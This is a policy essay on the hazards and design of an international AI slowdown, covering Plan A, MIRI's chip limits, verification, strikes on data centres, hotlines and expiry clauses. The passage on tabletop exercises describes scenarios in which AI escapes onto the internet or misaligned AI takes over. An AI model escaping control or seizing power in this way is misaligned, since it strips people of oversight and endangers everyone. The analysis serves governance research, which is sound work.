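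Subtracting the hazards of racing from those of a slowdown works only if the slowdown replaces the race. If the agreement collapses and the race resumes, the world faces the dangers of both. Overhang could also make the second race worse than the first. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if Plan A broke down, the takeoff could be about ten times as fast. An analyst should therefore multiply the hazards of racing by the chance that the slowdown avoids a race, and subtract only the result.

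For example, if half of all slowdowns ended in an equally dangerous race, a slowdown would avoid, on average, only three of the race's six percentage points of risk. An enforcement hazard of 0.5% a year would cancel that benefit in about six years.

### What about a hundred war games?

The AI Futures Project has explored both paths in about 100 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. Most began a few months before AI could automate AI research, with no agreement in place. Kokotajlo says these games usually involved a race and rising international tension, and often ended with AI systems that could easily have taken over. In three or four, governments shut down most data centres, but by then an AI had escaped onto the internet and at least one great power was running a secret project.

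About ten games began with the United States and China already willing to try something like Plan A. These games went much better on average, but some still ended badly. In about two of them, governments restricted computing power for years without making much progress on alignment, then a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AI took over. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

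These games are useful for finding ways a plan might fail, but they can't supply the probabilities for a model, because the players chose their own moves and the person playing the AI often decided whether it was misaligned. The Plan A games also skipped the hardest political step by assuming that both countries wanted a deal.

Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, and he thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. The 15% covers total catastrophe from any cause, so an analyst who uses it should not add a separate enforcement hazard to it.

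### Working with guesses

Because the inputs are so uncertain, trying a range of values to find where the answer changes is more useful than relying on a single best estimate. The next table does this for a ten-year slowdown in the survival model, with r at 0.10, background hazard at 0.1% a year and no overhang. It shows the change in the chance of success, in percentage points, compared with launching at once.

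| Launch risk today | Net hazard of 0.1% a year | Net hazard of 0.5% a year | Net hazard of 2% a year | Net hazard at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.2 | −2.6 | −15.4 | 0.23% a year |
| 20% | +10.8 | +7.2 | −4.9 | 1.4% a year |
| 50% | +30.0 | +26.9 | +16.1 | 4.8% a year |

The last column gives break-even values for the net hazard. Judging whether the hazard exceeds a break-even value is often easier than estimating the hazard itself. Someone who puts launch risk at 20% only needs to decide whether the net hazard is likely to be above 1.4% a year, because the slowdown is worthwhile whether the hazard is 0.3% or 0.6%. For someone who puts launch risk at 5%, the slowdown is worthwhile if the hazard is 0.1% but not if it is 0.5%, so better evidence about enforcement would be very valuable.

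Guesses about the inputs also tend to be correlated. If alignment is hard, launch risk is probably high and safety research is probably slow, which means a low r. Suppose launch risk is equally likely to be 20% with an r of 0.20 or 80% with an r of 0.02. With a net hazard of 0.5%, a ten-year slowdown raises the chance of success by about 12 percentage points in either case. But an analyst who averaged the inputs first, using a launch risk of 50% and an r of 0.11, would get a gain of more than 28 points. The averaged inputs describe a world where superintelligence is very dangerous but also fairly easy to make safe, which matches neither case.

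The hazards of racing and enforcement are similarly linked, because leaders who believe that superintelligence would bring lasting military dominance have more reason both to attack a rival during a race and to bomb a suspected cheater during a ban. An analyst who raises the estimate of one hazard because leaders hold this belief should usually raise the other too, so the difference between the two estimates may change much less than either estimate does.

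## How could a slowdown be designed to reduce these hazards?

Governments can make most enforcement hazards larger or smaller by changing how they run a slowdown, but a measure that reduces one hazard often increases another. For instance, restricting research would shrink the overhang after a ban but require officials to watch many more people.

### Who should do the pausing?

Bostrom compares a pause by a leading developer, a moratorium by one government and an international prohibition.

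| Form of pause | What ends it | Hazards it mostly avoids | Hazards it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer spends its lead on safety | A competitor catches up | War over violations, surveillance, permanence | Few, but the pause may be too short to help |
| One government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Disputes over foreign inspections | Military AI projects, AI-assisted coups, a halt that lasts too long |
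| Many countries agree on a prohibition | The members end it, or it collapses | Military exemptions, development moving abroad | Accusations of cheating, a worldwide control apparatus, permanence |

A developer that slows down while it is ahead needs no inspectors, and its competitors might join the pause if the danger was obvious. But a short lead adds little safety. If safety research lowers launch risk by about 10% a year, three extra months would reduce a 20% risk only to 19.5%. At the much faster pace in Gan's model, the same three months would reduce it to about 15%.

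A government can make a pause last longer, though any exemption for national security would favour military projects. Bostrom thinks rules that allow development once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but he doubts officials could write precise enough criteria.

An international prohibition could also cover military projects, which would reduce the danger of coups. Bostrom also outlines a more limited agreement for when American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. Idle data centres use little power, so inspectors could check them without reading code or deciding whether a computation was legal. The owners would lose income from those sites, which is a reason to keep the pause short.

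### Should a pause come early or late?

Bostrom favors moving quickly until a system is ready to launch, then pausing briefly before releasing it widely. During the pause, researchers could test the actual system and use it in their work. Bostrom expects safety progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years and very slow after that. In his life-expectancy model, the best length for this pause is often between a few months and a few years.

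A short pause also leaves less time for enforcement to go wrong. Even if enforcing a tense, late pause carried a 2% annual risk of catastrophe, a one-year pause would add less risk than a 12.6-year slowdown at 0.5% a year, which would add about 6%.

MIRI's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) warns that waiting makes a later halt harder to enforce and more intrusive. It lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. Two are better algorithms and new kinds of AI that need much less compute. The other three are training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing one that can keep itself running without people.

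If governments waited two and a half years to impose MIRI's 16-chip limit, they would have to start at one chip instead, given the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. They would also have ten times as much compute to track if the world's compute doubles every nine months.

Enforcement would become much harder once somebody had trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it, so inspectors would have to monitor very small clusters. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has destroyed them all.

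Bostrom's late pause would begin at about this point. One company could hold back its own model without anyone having to search small clusters, as long as nobody stole the model. A worldwide pause at that stage might require far more surveillance than an earlier one.

*The Closing Window* recommends steps short of an immediate halt. Governments would trace existing chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chip-making equipment from spreading. The United States and China would also exchange information about large data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* likewise concludes that research and policy now could make later agreements cheaper to verify. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extended cooperation from 18.9 to 31.8 months.

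Governments could take all these steps and still pause late, as Bostrom recommends. But the preparations have hazards of their own. A government could use chips that always report their location to track its critics, even if no halt followed. *The Closing Window* also notes that a state expecting a ban may stockpile chips first.

The main remaining disagreement is whether developers could safely create the system that Bostrom wants them to study. If they could contain it, they would probably learn more from a month's pause late in development than from a month's pause early on. If it might escape, or a rival might steal it, governments would need to halt development sooner. MIRI favours acting early because nobody knows how to recognise the last safe moment to stop in advance, but a pause that came too early could leave people unwilling to accept another when it would help more.

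### Plan A: a decade of slower development

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026 as the scenario *AI 2040*, combines a long slowdown with a late pause. The project describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

| Period | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| Around 2030 | The United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and bring nearly all AI chips under monitoring |
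| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models in monitored data centres, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at AI as capable as top human experts, and vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment |
| 2040 | Governments give AI systems they trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and development of superintelligence resumes |

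The two governments would order chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and would move existing chips to sites that each country's auditors could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could track down 98.5% of existing chips. 80,000 Hours reports that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would still regulate its own companies.

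Frontier developers would have to publish their training methods and other research, though customers' conversations would stay private. Publication should make it harder to hide dangerous work or secretly build political loyalties into a model. *total research transparency would be nice* adds that people could learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. But secret projects could read the same research.

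Scott Alexander gives several reasons for ending a slowdown within a decade or two. The agreement might collapse, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did after a few years. A secret project using the hidden 1.5% of chips might reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, after a little over a decade. A longer slowdown would also add to the background hazard and require more intrusive enforcement as chips and algorithms improved.

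Yet the plan allows the mid-2030s pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Governments would then have to choose between launching an unsafe system and relying on an agreement that, according to the plan, is likely to weaken.

The plan discourages cheating partly by making it unlikely to succeed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes its estimate that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of victory. The commenter objects that China might still gain by signing and cheating, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the covert project failed.

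Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with open violations. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them coded messages. If one side broke the deal, the other could destroy the compute built since the deal began, which should return both roughly to where they started. The plan is therefore meant to reduce both the danger of war and the overhang.

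A strike on a remote site in a third country should be less likely to start a nuclear war than one near a rival's capital. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) similarly recommends building data centres away from cities. But a government needs less evidence to justify an attack that does less harm. Suppose that moving a data centre cut the chance that a strike on it would start a nuclear war from 5% to 0.05%, and so cut the strike's expected death toll from 100 million to one million. A government that thought a breakout had a 50% chance of killing everyone could then justify a strike if it saw a 0.025% chance that the site was being used for one, rather than 2.5%. Each strike would be much less likely to start a nuclear war, but false alarms would lead to more strikes.

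### What critics say about Plan A

Plan A would slow progress in algorithms more than in chips, so it could create a very large overhang. Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times more compute by 2033 than in 2030, and 10,000 times more by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheater could also use every published algorithm that regulators had banned.

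The threat to destroy compute is meant to deter cheating, but Forethought doubts that governments would carry it out. The fear of retaliation that discourages nuclear attacks could protect a cheater under Plan A. If the United States broke the deal, China might hesitate to destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's.

China would also lose more of its relative position. In the plan, American companies have less than twice as much compute as Chinese companies by 2040, but the reserve that the United States keeps from before the deal is ten times as large as China's. The two governments might also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robot-run industry, because a cheater could otherwise use them to rebuild quickly.

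Even a fully verifiable deal might appeal to neither the US nor China. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, China would see it as containment.

Another commenter on the project's blog finds the prospect of the American and Chinese governments monitoring all compute in real time at least as frightening as superintelligence. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the project's deal would create a central planner for the world. This addresses the worry about world government better than the worry about surveillance.

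MIRI's Nate Soares has the opposite concern, that the plan permits too much. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Soares as doubting that people working with AI on alignment would reach the right answers. Soares thinks the plan's best chance is to produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down completely. The AI Futures Project expects a shutdown agreement to be unstable, so it does not recommend starting with one.

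### How the main design choices compare

The table gives the likely effect of each measure on the five main hazards, compared with the same slowdown without that measure. A dash means little effect. These are rough judgements, and the details of an agreement could change them.

| Measure | War | False alarms | Surveillance | Permanence | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt chip growth along with training | Mixed | – | Lower | Higher | Lower |
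| Publish frontier research | Lower | Lower | Higher | – | Higher |
| Put new data centres in third countries | Lower per strike | Higher | – | – | Lower |
| Enter in stages | Lower | Lower | – | – | Higher if chip limits come last |
| Crisis hotline | Lower | Lower | – | – | – |
| Joint technical review before any response | Lower | Lower | – | – | – |
| Several parties control monitoring data | – | Slower to resolve | Lower | – | – |
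| Expiry date with renewal votes | Higher near the date | – | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Ease limits in steps | Lower | – | Lasts longer | Mixed | Lower |

The table leaves out how easily a real cheater could succeed. Joint reviews and shared control of data can both give a cheater more time.

### Should chip growth stop too?

Forethought suggests reversing Plan A's approach by stopping the growth of compute and letting software improve slowly. If the agreement collapsed, nobody could suddenly use thousands of times more chips. Governments could also change their minds more easily, because they could allow more chips later, whereas few would willingly destroy valuable data centres.

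Plan A favours chips because capability gained from more compute may be safer than capability gained from new algorithms. A very large model can reason in text that people can read, while a smaller, more efficient one might reason in a form they can't. New algorithms could also leak to secret projects.

Freezing chip production would reduce the overhang but make hidden chips more valuable. If a country hid 1.5% of its chips, its secret project would have about 1/66 as much compute as its legal sites. If legal compute then grew a hundredfold, the ratio would fall to about 1/6,600, and legal AI would probably be far better at defending against anything the secret project built. A freeze would prevent that growth, and it could also make a halt harder to end if chip companies closed factories and lost skilled workers.

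The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial precedent. It stopped most battleship construction for ten years, and the naval powers competed in building heavy cruisers instead. A limit on AI chips might likewise push companies towards chips that fall just below the limit. But stopping production can also slow a race after the limits end. Britain's capacity to make armour plate shrank so much that it had to order some from Czechoslovakia when it rearmed in the late 1930s.

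### How could countries enter an agreement in stages?

In Plan A, as described in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries declare their compute, pause new training runs while they negotiate, and then resume under joint rules. Governments can check each stage before they give up anything more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras, without waiting for new technology such as chips that can prove their own location.

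Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would avoid a confrontation at the start and also slow China, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. The United States would still lose part of its lead if China declined.

The nuclear deal with Iran shows how stages can build confidence. In November 2013, Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme in return for limited relief from sanctions. The full deal followed in 2015. Other countries did not lift their main nuclear sanctions until January 2016, after inspectors had confirmed that Iran had removed thousands of centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. The United States still left the deal in 2018, even though the stages had worked as planned.

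A country's first declaration is likely to contain mistakes, and other governments may take them for cheating. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Samples suggested it had made more, and when inspectors demanded access to two other sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa's early declarations also contained discrepancies, but inspectors resolved them after the government opened its sites and records. An AI agreement could give countries several months to correct their chip registers without punishment, although a cheater could use that time to hide chips.

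The order of the stages matters too. If limits on training began years before limits on chip production, an overhang would build up in between.

### How could governments slow down their response to an alarm?

A crisis hotline costs almost nothing and gives an accused government a chance to explain itself before anyone acts. During the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials needed about half a day to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader. The two countries set up a direct line the next year. During the 1967 Middle East war, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet Union that American aircraft were going to help a damaged American ship, so that nobody would mistake them for an attack.

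A hotline between governments fails if one side doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. An AI agreement could require each government to answer within a few hours, and could let technical staff talk even when their leaders refused to.

Members could also promise not to punish or attack anyone until scientists from both sides and from neutral countries had examined the evidence. A dispute over nuclear tests provides a precedent. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. Many seismologists thought the American estimates were too high, because the rock beneath the Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion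 at its own test site. The joint measurements helped settle how to verify the limit, and the treaty that set it came into force in 1990.

That dispute lasted for years, but an AI crisis might allow only days. The MIRI draft gives an accused country five days to explain itself, and even that would be far too long if an overhang had shortened an intelligence explosion to one day. Limiting the overhang therefore also gives governments more time to recognise a false alarm.

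Forethought considers a much riskier way to deal with short deadlines, which is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval after a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would remove the last person who could notice a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

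### Who should control the monitoring data?

If one government controls the data from AI inspections, it can misuse company secrets or invent evidence against a rival. The international organisation that monitors nuclear tests sends data from its stations to every member, so a small country can check a great power's accusation. Sharing AI inspection data this widely could spread trade secrets and dangerous algorithms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which is still a working draft, proposes a system that rival states could add to existing hardware to check what the hardware is doing while protecting private information.

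Governments could also encrypt detailed records and divide the keys. Suppose the United States, China and a neutral body each hold one key. Each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive request and a 20% chance of refusing a legitimate one, and they decide independently.

| Keys needed to open the records | Abusive requests that succeed | Legitimate requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One named holder's | 10% | 20% |
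| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Requiring all three keys protects best against abuse, but it would block nearly half of legitimate investigations. Requiring any two of the three would block fewer of them than relying on a single keyholder, and would also protect better against abuse. But real governments would not decide independently. The United States and China might cooperate against a smaller country, and either might refuse every request that concerned its own military.

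### How should the restrictions end?

An expiry date makes governments decide whether they still need a ban. Suppose two governments must both renew an agreement every five years, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of each renewal is then 81%, and the chance that the agreement lasts 30 years is about 35%. An expiry date therefore gives some protection against a permanent ban, but it could also end a useful one, and each country might prepare to race to develop AI as the date approached.

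An AI agreement could require members to vote on extending it a year or more before it expires, so that they have time to negotiate a replacement or an orderly end. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it only days before it would have expired in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty ended in 2026 without a replacement.

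Expiry dates don't guarantee that surveillance will end. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress set some new surveillance powers to expire in 2005. It renewed them several times, and the power to demand business records did not lapse until 2020. Governments could hold separate votes on inspections and training limits, so that renewing one would not renew the other.

Easing limits in steps would avoid the sudden rush that can follow an expiry date. The US National Institutes of Health did this with recombinant DNA research, issuing strict rules in 1976 and beginning to relax them in 1978, as the experiments proved less dangerous than scientists had feared. Plan A's capability ceiling works similarly, except that both countries have to raise it together.

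Regulators could make each step depend on safety tests, but the tests might provide little information. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time. A system with a 50% risk would pass all five only 3% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but passing them doesn't reliably show that a system is safe. Small steps would at least let regulators stop before the next one if something went wrong.

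An agreement also has to specify what happens when its members can't agree on the next step. Keeping the limits in place makes a permanent ban more likely, while raising them automatically could let AI advance before it is safe. A compromise would let compute limits rise automatically in small steps, but require a vote before AI passed the level of top human experts, the level at which Plan A would pause development.
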